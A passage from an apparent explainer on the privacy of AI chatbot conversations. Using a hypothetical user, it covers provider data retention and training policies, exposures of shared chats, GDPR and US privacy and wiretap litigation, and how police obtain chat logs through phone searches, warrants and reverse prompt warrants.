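Companies revise these terms often, so the older entries may no longer be accurate. The DeepSeek entry is the least certain, partly because the policy Christakis cites is on a different web domain from DeepSeek's main site. Grok's terms depend on where a person uses it. On the social network X, users can opt out of training, but X's January 2026 terms give the company a license to use prompts and replies "for any purpose". To Christakis, this appears to undercut the opt-out.

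### Business accounts and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts or from its API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. It keeps API prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a threat of harm requires it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same basic limit for its API.

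Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to see what its users write. If Mara asked her custody questions from her work account, OpenAI would be less likely to train on them, but her employer might be able to read them.

Some business customers obtain zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and replies after answering. OpenAI must approve each customer, and the option is not available for consumer accounts like Mara's. It also has several gaps:

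- Features that exist to store things, such as saved conversation threads and uploaded files, still store them.
- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them.
- Outside services that a developer connects to the model follow their own retention rules.
- OpenAI can withdraw the option for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing, and may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag.

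The term also binds only the model's provider. If Mara used a sleep app built on OpenAI's API, the app's maker could store every message even if OpenAI kept nothing.

In 2026, the two companies disagreed about whether their strongest models were safe to offer on these terms. Starting June 9, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) required it to keep prompts and replies for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026), and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models.

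In August, OpenAI announced an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its software looks for suspicious patterns across many requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but do not see the messages. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system and said eligible customers could use its new Fable 5.1 model with zero retention until the system was ready.

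### Chats that became public

Some of the largest exposures of AI conversations came from share features. In the summer of 2025, search engines listed thousands of ChatGPT conversations whose users had created a public link and ticked a box that made the chat discoverable. Some users had apparently not understood what the box did, and OpenAI withdrew the option. That August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Grok's share button had created a public web page for each shared conversation without warning users that search engines could find it.

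Meta had a similar problem in June 2025, when people using its AI app posted personal questions to a public feed, some apparently by mistake. Someone like Mara, who creates a link to show her sister one answer, could easily overlook that the page contains the whole conversation.

Conversations have also been exposed without users sharing them. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Separately, a misconfigured database exposed logs from a chatbot app, including uploaded documents and highly sensitive questions. Hoodline (2026), citing the security company Malwarebytes, reports that the developer secured the database after learning of the exposure. The same article describes browser extensions that copy text from chat windows and send it to outside servers. These extensions can take a conversation even if the provider stores nothing, because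 they copy the text in the user's browser.

### Do the reasons for keeping and reading chats hold up?

Providers' strongest argument for keeping chats is that some misuse becomes visible only over time. An attacker can divide a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, or spread them over several accounts. Anthropic told its business customers that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including cases where someone had stolen a customer's login details. It said these were difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

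The new systems for business customers weaken the argument that staff must be able to read what the company keeps. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that software can look for such patterns in data their own employees cannot see. This would be harder for consumers, because a business customer provides the storage and investigates the alerts itself. Mara has no security department, and the provider could not rely on a user it suspected of fraud to investigate herself. The systems are also too new for anyone to know how much misuse they miss.

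Companies also say they need real conversations to improve their products. Reviewers can catch mistakes that users never report, and Christakis does not object to all such work. He objects that "improvement" can mean training a model, fixing software or building safety filters, and that providers often put these under a single setting. ChatGPT already lets people keep their history while opting out of training, so providers do not need to make users choose between the two, as Gemini does, to maintain quality.

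Consent is a weak justification if users don't know what they are agreeing to. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 45% of Americans said chatbot companies should never store health information.

The third reason is the safety of users, such as when someone writes about suicide. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health, with no training or ads, short storage and very limited human access. It would also use encryption and, where possible, confidential computing, which processes data in hardware that the operator cannot inspect. He would still let people read chats in narrowly defined emergencies. This exception would be hard to write, because messages about suicide are among the most private that users send and the most likely to trigger it. A rule narrow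 enough to keep most of these chats private might miss someone in danger.

### If Mara presses delete

Suppose Mara uses ChatGPT and deletes the chat about waking at 4 a.m. It disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The saved memory that she "may be depressed" can remain until she deletes it too, since OpenAI lists memories separately from chats. A medical letter she uploaded can also remain until she deletes it, if ChatGPT saved it to her file library.

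A copy of the chat itself may also remain after Mara deletes it, if she allowed training and OpenAI had already removed her identity from the copy and separated it from her account. The company can also keep a chat longer for legal or security reasons.

Deleting a Claude chat removes it from Anthropic's storage within 30 days and keeps it out of future training. According to Christakis, deletion also overrides the five-year retention period that applies when a user allows training. But if Mara had clicked a feedback button, Anthropic would keep the data tied to that feedback for five years, and it could keep a flagged chat for up to two years. With Gemini, a chat that a reviewer had already seen could remain in a separate store for up to three years, and she could not delete it.

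OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed about 98% "in whole or in part". That figure does not separate full deletions from partial ones.

To have the best chance of leaving nothing with OpenAI, Mara would have needed to turn off training before her first message and never use the feedback buttons. She would also have needed to delete the chats, the note and any saved files, then wait 30 days.

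## Which rights a user can enforce against a provider

Mara can opt out of having her chats used for training, or delete a chat, because her provider offers those settings, which it could withdraw. She also has legal rights that the provider must honor whatever its terms say. In Germany, one law would give her rights over almost everything the provider holds about her. In California, her rights are narrower and come from several statutes, many of which only public authorities can enforce.

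### How the GDPR works

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Mara's prompts qualify because they are linked to her account, even if she never types her name. The law also applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU.

A company needs a legal basis for each use it makes of personal data. A contract with the user covers what the service requires, such as sending the user's question to the model and returning an answer. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" without asking the user if it has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and can show that the user's own interests do not outweigh it. OpenAI uses this basis to train on European users' chats. Special category data, such as health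 data, needs a further justification, often explicit consent, though lawyers disagree about when an inference counts as such data.

The law also limits how a company can use data for new purposes. If a company stores Mara's question about a medicine so that she can return to the chat, it may not use the question for a purpose incompatible with that one. Using it to choose an advertisement may be incompatible, depending on what the company told her and what she would reasonably expect.

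Mara's main rights over the log are access, erasure and objection. Access entitles her to a copy of her data and an explanation of why the company has it, how long it will keep it and who has received it. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the Austrian postal service that a company must normally name the specific recipients if the person asks. The same year, it ruled in a case about a Finnish bank that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his records, though usually not which staff. Neither case involved a chatbot, but the reasoning seems to apply to human review of chats, so providers that don't tell European users about these reviews may be disclosing less than the law requires.

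Mara can demand erasure if, for example, the company no longer needs the data or had no right to use it. The company may refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. Erasure is much harder to define for a model that has already trained on her chats. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators must judge each model separately.

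The right to object applies when a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data. If a user objects, the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue, and it must always stop using the data for direct marketing. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to block Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object. That preliminary ruling is weak support for training on private chats, since people who post publicly expect strangers to read what they write.

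### Italy's cases against OpenAI and Replika

Italy's data protection authority has tested these rules most directly. In March 2023, after the bug that exposed the titles of some users' chats, it banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. It lifted the ban a few weeks later on several conditions. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The authority alleged that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had explained its practices poorly, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not reported the bug to the authority.

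In March 2026, Rome's ordinary court annulled the whole decision without ruling on any of these allegations. It considered only which country's regulator could act (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one country normally answers to that country's regulator for data processing that affects people in several EU countries. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and Ireland's regulator recognized it as the company's EU base on February 15, 2024, nine months before the fine.

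The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland the files on continuing violations. The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless a final decision has been made. The opinion says the problem arises "mainly" with continuing violations, and the court reasoned that "mainly" would make no sense unless the rule also covered completed ones. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

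ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. The ruling makes some sense because a single regulator can reach one answer for the whole EU, but it also lets a company move a nearly finished case by opening an office elsewhere in the EU. When the firm published its commentary in June 2026, more than three years after the ban, nobody had decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT.

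In 2025, the Italian authority fined the American company Luka €5 million over Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner. According to the EDPB's *AI*, a summary of the decision, the violations included having no proper legal basis, giving users too little information and failing to build in adequate protections. The Italian Data Protection Authority's *AI* (2025), its press notice on the fine, also announces a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model and mentions an appeal against the fine. The subtitle of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), "One Fine, Zero Survivors", leaves out the Replika fine. Even so, Mara can cite little settled law about chatbots from these cases.

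### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, while giving people an unconditional right to object. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the person. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to drop the narrower definition.

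The proposed change most relevant to Mara would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a patient could obtain a copy of his dental records without giving a reason, even if he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. Under the proposal, if Mara asked for her chats to prepare for the custody hearing, a provider might call her request abusive.

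The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the package. ADVANT Nctm still treated its outcome as undecided in June 2026. The existing GDPR applies until any changes take effect.

### Deception and state privacy law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2023, the online counseling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep health information private and then shared it with Facebook and other companies for advertising. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how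 their companion chatbots work and how the companies use what people tell the chatbots.

The FTC's power over a provider depends largely on what the provider has said. If a provider promised not to use Mara's chats for advertising and did so anyway, the FTC could call that deception. If the provider had clearly announced the practice, the FTC would need to show that it was unfair, which requires substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid. Mara cannot sue under the FTC Act herself.

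State attorneys general have similar powers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The attorneys general mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, but they also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims separately. On October 13, a mother filed a proposed class action over data from her two children.

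About twenty states have general privacy statutes, and California's CCPA is among the strongest. Mara can ask a covered company for the specific information it holds about her, and she can have it corrected or deleted. She can also stop the company from selling her data or sharing it for advertising across sites and apps. In 2025, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after California's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had shared with advertisers article titles suggesting a reader's diagnosis. A chat about a medicine could suggest a diagnosis just as clearly.

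The CCPA also lets users limit some uses of sensitive information, but exempts information that a company does not use to infer characteristics about a person. OpenAI's promise not to process sensitive data to infer such characteristics closely follows the wording of this exemption. Mara could not sue OpenAI just for ignoring her request, because the CCPA allows private suits only over certain data breaches. The attorney general or the California Privacy Protection Agency would have to act.

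### Why HIPAA rarely helps

HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and contractors that handle patient information for them. Whether it protects health information therefore depends on who holds it. Mara's doctor must protect what she says about her sleep, but a company running a consumer chatbot usually has no such duty under HIPAA if she types the same words to it. If she uploads a letter from her doctor, HIPAA still applies to the doctor's copy but not to the copy she gave the chatbot company. But if her clinic supplied a chatbot to its patients, HIPAA would normally apply to both the clinic and the company running the chatbot for it.

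Some states have tried to fill this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service needs, requires a separate signed authorization to sell the data, and allows individuals to sue. If Mara lived in Seattle, she would have a much better chance of enforcing a claim about her medication questions. California's medical confidentiality law treats some mental health apps like health care providers, but only if they market themselves as helping to provide mental health services. That probably includes an app sold as a therapist but not Mara's general assistant.

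### Statutes written for chatbots

By March 2026, states were considering 98 bills specifically about chatbots, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). Most deal with safety or disclosure, but some restrict what companies can do with conversations.

Utah's HB 452, from 2025, has some of the clearest rules on data. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those between a therapist and a client, if the company presents them as providing therapy or a reasonable person would think they could. The company may not sell a Utah user's messages or identifiable health information, and may share them only in limited circumstances, such as with a contractor the chatbot needs to work. It also may not use messages to choose or tailor most advertisements. These protections apply without the user having to change a setting. But the law would be hard to apply to a general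 assistant that people use for emotional support.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Companies must have a procedure for responding to messages about suicide and must give minors additional warnings. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The statute does little about ordinary chat logs. Its main data rule bars users' personal information from the annual reports that companies must send the state starting in July 2027.

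A later bill, SB 1119, would go much further for children. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 1 hearing, describes a default setting that would delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to turn on memory. Companies could not sell a child's information or use data about the child to target advertising. The bill would bar chatbots from trying to diagnose a child's mental health, with some exceptions. If a child's account was linked to a parent's and showed a substantial risk of harm, the company would have to notify the parent within 12 hours. The notice might protect the child, but it would also reduce the child's privacy at home.

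The Senate had passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 before the July hearing. That vote alone did not make the bill law, and the governor had vetoed a related bill in 2025, so a parent would need to check what California enacted before relying on these rules. Even if enacted, the rules would not protect Mara, because she is an adult.

### Wiretap suits over chat data

Users can rarely sue under privacy statutes, so many plaintiffs turn to wiretap laws, which were written to stop people from listening in on telephone calls. Bhavsar, Hancock and Bryant (2026), in *AI Legal Watch*, cite a count of wiretap suits over companies' chatbots that rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. In many of these suits, the plaintiff says that an outside vendor secretly listened to a conversation with a business's customer service chatbot.

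The California Invasion of Privacy Act bars an outsider from reading a communication in transit without the consent of everyone in it, and bars a company from helping the outsider do so. A user can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss. Federal wiretap law protects users less because one party's consent is usually enough, and the chatbot company is a party to the conversation.

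In May 2026, Amargo Couture of San Diego brought such a case against OpenAI. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by her lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, alleges that ChatGPT's website contained tracking code from Meta and Google. When a page with Meta's code loads, the code makes the user's browser send Meta a separate message with details of the page request. If the user is logged in to Facebook, a cookie sent with that message identifies her account. Couture says she entered questions about her health and finances in a browser with active Facebook and Google accounts. She alleges that OpenAI thereby helped two advertising companies intercept her communications.

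Couture will have to prove what the code sent, because the wiretap claim depends on the contents of the communication. A page's address may reveal that someone used ChatGPT without revealing what they typed.

OpenAI's main defense is consent. The company argues that Couture accepted terms telling users that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI can argue this without admitting that it sent her prompts to Meta or Google, because at this stage the court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would break the law.

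Couture rewrote her complaint before the judge ruled on OpenAI's first request to dismiss it. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*, reports that the new version quotes the company's publicity, including a description of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day. Couture argues that OpenAI encourages people to reveal things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or close friend. OpenAI replies that its policies allow it to share prompts on any subject, including health and money, with vendors and service providers. In August, the judge tentatively scheduled a hearing for November 2. She had not ruled on the consent argument when Drecksler's report appeared.

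Rulings in related cases do not clearly favor either side:

- Lia (2026), in *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat*, reports that a privacy policy can still defeat a case at this early stage. She adds that courts continue to require plaintiffs to show the disclosure of "highly offensive" information before they can sue in federal court. Questions about health should meet that test more easily than ordinary browsing.
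- A California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The dispute was about where the case should be heard, but a user who never had proper notice of the terms may not have accepted the privacy provisions either.
- Holland & Knight (2026) describe a court that allowed a claim over an outside company's undisclosed analysis of conversations, including the detection of sentiment. In January, a court in Illinois dismissed a federal wiretap claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics.
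- Another judge dismissed a suit over Gemini's alleged access to private emails and chats because the plaintiffs had not said specifically what data Google took. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that they may try again.

A 2024 ruling suggests how a court might treat OpenAI's terms. The federal appeals court that covers California revived a suit by users of Google's Chrome browser, saying the lower court should have asked whether a reasonable user reading Google's disclosures would have understood that she was agreeing to the particular practice. A reasonable ChatGPT user might expect "vendors and service providers" to include a company that stores data for OpenAI, but not an advertising company that can link her visit to her Facebook profile. On the wording of the terms alone, Couture seems to have the better argument, though her case could still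 fail if the trackers never sent what she typed.

### Is accepting the terms really consent?

Companies have good reasons to rely on written terms. They cannot negotiate with hundreds of millions of users, and asking them to consent to each vendor separately would probably lead people to click without reading, as many do with cookie banners. Written terms also let a careful user learn what the company does before she signs up.

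Batt (2026), in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*, argues that clicking "I agree" on a general privacy policy might not count as consent under California's wiretap law, which she says requires affirmative, informed agreement. One suit she discusses accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of sending conversations to Meta and Google even when people used its "Incognito" mode. The plaintiff withdrew the case before any court decided whether this was true. Batt also notes that a chatbot may wrongly assure users that everything they write is confidential, and it is unclear whether the company would have to honor that assurance.

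Mara may have accepted the terms when she wanted help with a recipe, long before the custody dispute. She could not have known what she would later tell the assistant, so her agreement is little evidence of whether she would have chosen to share it. She also could not consent for the other parent, whose behavior she describes in her chats.

Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI discloses in its help pages that contractors may read some chats, so the case may depend on whether users had fair notice.

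Better consent screens would help companies defend against these suits, and Batt accepts that companies could overcome all the claims against Perplexity by seeking informed consent. But better screens would not necessarily reduce how much companies share. Utah's ban protects even users who click through every consent screen, and the GDPR's legitimate interests test requires a company to weigh users' interests even when it does not ask for permission. For conversations about health, such rules are likely to protect more people than clearer consent screens would.

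### The request Mara could send

If Mara uses ChatGPT, she should ask OpenAI for a copy of her data before asking it to delete anything, because it cannot send her a chat it has erased. She should also speak to her lawyer before deleting anything about her custody dispute, since a court can penalize someone who destroys relevant evidence.

In outline, her request would:

1. identify her account and say which law she is using;
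2. ask for her prompts, the replies, uploaded files, saved memories and any broader summary of her;
3. ask for safety flags, scores and estimates linked to her account, such as a predicted age;
4. ask who received her data, whether anyone reviewed her chats, and whether OpenAI used them for training;
5. state that, once she has the copy, she will ask OpenAI to delete the data and list anything it keeps, with the reason.

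The two versions would differ in what she could insist on.

| | From California | From Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Law | CCPA | GDPR, Articles 15 (access), 17 (erasure) and 21 (objection) |
| Time to answer | 45 days, or up to 90 with an extension | One month, or up to three with an extension |
| Who received the data | Categories of recipients | Names of recipients, in most cases |
| Human review | No clear right to the dates or reasons | Probably the dates and reasons, but not reviewers' names |
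| Training | Depends mainly on OpenAI's own setting | A legal right to object, which OpenAI can resist if it has compelling reasons |
| If OpenAI refuses | Complaint to the state agency or attorney general | Complaint to a German regulator, or a lawsuit |

From either place, she would probably receive a file containing her chats and basic account information. OpenAI would be more likely to resist disclosing her safety scores, perhaps because the scores could help people evade its checks. If she asked OpenAI to delete her data, she could expect it to confirm the deletion, subject to its usual legal and security exceptions. In California, OpenAI would also usually have to tell its service providers to delete the data. It probably would not retrain a model it had already trained on her chats.

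A complaint filed in Germany would probably go to the Irish regulator, which could take years to decide it. Mara could sue for compensation in Germany instead, but the amount might be small. In a 2024 case about data taken from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of personal data can be enough for compensation, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate.

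## When police and other authorities can get conversations

The CCPA and the GDPR let Mara ask for her own data, but they do little to stop the police from getting it because both allow official demands. Her protection against the state comes mostly from constitutional law and criminal procedure, and what those rules require depends on how the authorities seek the data. They can search Mara's phone, take a warrant to the provider, or ask the provider who typed a certain prompt. In an emergency they can ask without a warrant, and sometimes the provider contacts them first.

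### Searching the user's own phone

In September 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, suspected a student named Ryan Schaefer of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot. He let them search his phone, so they could read his ChatGPT conversations without OpenAI's help. On the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if he had smashed several cars, and later whether anyone could know it was him. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that he pleaded guilty and received five years' probation.

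Under *Riley v. California*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision, police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner. They don't need one if the owner consents, and the defense lawyer Michael Price told the Washington Post that most people do. The Post's review of a dozen court cases suggests that police often get conversations this way. But the review relied on public records and local news, and police do not have to present in court everything they collect.

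If someone refuses consent to a search, police can still search with a warrant. In *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* (2026), Clough reports that a federal judge in California refused to exclude ChatGPT images of a burning city, which investigators had found on an arson suspect's phone. The judge found that the government had relied on more than the suspect's presence near the scene to obtain its warrants.

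A phone search can also be broader than a request to the provider. An open app shows every chat and saved memory in the account, and no company lawyer checks whether the police are reading more than they should. A chat Mara had deleted would no longer appear in the app, though the provider might still have it.

### From bank records to location data

The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant for a search. A judge can issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the police will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what they may look for. Reading Mara's phone is plainly a search, but it is less clear that asking a company for its records about her is one. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, the main test has been whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

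In the 1970s, the Supreme Court twice ruled that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they had given to a business. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a bank's copies of checks and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the numbers a person had dialed on a landline. In both cases, the Court reasoned that the customer had handed over the information voluntarily and taken the risk that the company would pass it on. Read literally, this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave Mara's chats with no constitutional protection, because she sends every word to a company.

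Email did not fit the doctrine well. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a provider, so the police need a warrant to read them. The decision binds federal courts in only four states, but large technology companies adopted the warrant requirement as policy nationwide. The court also accepted that a user agreement might be broad enough to defeat that expectation, which left the government an argument for reading emails without a warrant.

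The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had no warrant when they obtained records of the cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search because the records revealed far more than checks or dialed numbers do, and because the suspect had not really shared them. Phones create these records automatically, and people can hardly live without a phone.

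The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. After a man stole $195,000 from a Virginia credit union, police used a geofence warrant, which is a warrant for a company's data on whose phones were near a certain place at a certain time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History feature, and that two hours of data was too little to count as a search.

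The Court rejected both arguments 6–3. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, said people do not give up their privacy just by using their phones in ordinary ways. She compared Location History to a personal journal and to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. Justice Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would instead ask whether the data was Chatrie's property. He thought it was, partly because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it.

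### Why a location case does not settle the matter

Chats fit both descriptions well. Mara writes hers, rereads them and can delete them. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove suggests in a TeachPrivacy post that the passage about a user's own material might play a large part in the future of the third-party doctrine.

But in *Chatrie*, the Court decided only that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location. It mentioned emails and documents as comparisons, which do not bind later courts. The Court also said that users do not truly share location data in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it, whereas Mara does want the company's model to use her prompt. Her lawyer could reply that she wants an answer from a machine, and that people who let an email service filter their spam are in the same position.

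Defense lawyers therefore need to cite more than *Chatrie*. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) advises them to use *Warshak* to argue that what a client wrote is private, and *Chatrie* to answer the claim that the client gave up that privacy by using the service. In May 2026, before *Chatrie* was decided, the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories.

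Justice Alito's dissent has the strongest arguments for the other side. He wrote that Google search histories fall squarely within the third-party doctrine and that the majority's holding on location does not, on its face, change this. If he is right about searches, the doctrine could cover prompts too. He also compared Google to the bank in *Miller*, because Google was using Chatrie's data for its own business rather than just storing it. A court could make the same comparison with a chatbot company that trains on conversations or uses them to choose advertisements. Justice Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had disclosed his public movements voluntarily.

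The Stanford law professor Orin Kerr also supported the government. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) accepts that people have Fourth Amendment rights in what he calls "virtual private lockers" online. But he argues that Chatrie probably lacked enough control over his location records for them to count, and that Chatrie had opted in. The majority was not persuaded by the argument about opting in. The argument about control might help Mara, because she has more control over a chat she wrote than Chatrie had over a log that Google compiled.

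The analogy is weaker for some of the other data her provider holds. She can read and delete the note that she "may be depressed", but she cannot see a safety score, which looks more like the company's own business record. A service's design could also matter. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a 2026 conference panel where speakers warned that users might have a weaker claim if plug-ins or AI agents passed their chats to several companies.

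In a survey cited in an outline on the website of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, half of AI users did not know that the authorities or a litigant could subpoena ChatGPT conversations. This could mean that people expect privacy, or only that they have not read the terms, so users' expectations do not settle whether police need a warrant to read chats. After *Chatrie*, courts seem more likely than not to require a warrant for the text of chats, but an appeals court could still decide otherwise.

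### What the Stored Communications Act adds

Prosecutors have been getting warrants anyway, probably because of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what communications and computing companies may disclose and sets out what the police need for each kind of information. A subpoena, which requires no finding of probable cause, is enough for basic account details such as a name or payment method. Certain other records require a court order, and the contents of communications generally require a warrant.

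Whether the warrant rule covers Mara depends first on whether a prompt is the "contents" of an electronic communication. Riana Pfefferkorn reports in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that two surveillance law experts, Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, say it is, even though no human receives it. She adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and have counted search queries as contents. She thinks the model's replies also qualify because the Act covers any information about the meaning of a communication.

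The company must also be either an "electronic communication service", which lets users send or receive communications, or a "remote computing service", which offers the public storage or processing. Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies fit at least one of these categories. The first is an awkward fit because a chatbot company receives the message itself, while an email provider passes it on to someone else. The second fits better, since the company processes Mara's prompt and stores the result. However, the Act's protection for such content applies only if the company lacks permission to use it for other purposes, so a court might exclude a company that trains on chats.

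The speakers in the Perkins Coie account thought many chatbots fell into both categories, but accepted that a court might disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated. In that case, the Act would not stop an AI company from voluntarily giving chats to the police, and Mara would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment and state law.

Even when the Act covers a company, some readings of it let police obtain messages without a warrant if the messages are more than 180 days old or the user has already opened them. *Warshak* held that obtaining email this way is unconstitutional. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes a single warrant rule for all content. It also proposes letting courts exclude evidence obtained in violation of specified parts of the Act, which current law does not provide for.

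California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act already goes further. It requires state and local police to get a warrant for most electronic communication information, whatever its age, and lets a defendant ask a court to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence. The law would apply if Mara's local police sought her conversations, but not if the FBI did.

### Warrants to OpenAI and xAI

Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, faces federal charges of defrauding its investors. In June 2026, he asked a judge in Manhattan to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records. Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, reports that Kim called the demand too broad and said it would expose his communications with his lawyers. The judge, Lorna Schofield, initially told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled.

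She then refused to block the warrant, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. She did not decide whether privilege covered any of the chats, but left Kim free to claim it for particular items later. Kim had a chance to object in advance, but people usually learn of a warrant served on a provider only after the provider has complied, and a court can order the provider not to disclose the warrant.

The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, the maker of Grok. Salgado, quoted on the defense lawyer John Wesley Hall's blog, says prosecutors seem to treat this data with the same respect as email.

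OpenAI says it discloses content only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". Pfefferkorn quotes xAI as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves unclear whether a subpoena could be enough for a user's prompts. If neither the courts nor Congress requires a warrant, this difference could decide whether a judge considers the evidence before the police see the chats.

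Anthropic says it rejects requests that are too broad and notifies affected users unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. Users need this notice to be able to challenge a request.

OpenAI reports few government requests for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the number is growing quickly. The latest figures are on its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Requests for account data only | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
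|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. A year earlier, it had done so for 10 of 13. The counts leave out phone searches, so they understate how often investigators read people's chats.

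### Reverse prompt warrants

A reverse prompt warrant orders a provider to identify users from something they typed. The first known example came from a child abuse investigation in Maine in 2025. The anonymous administrator of several dark web sites told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and he shared the answer.

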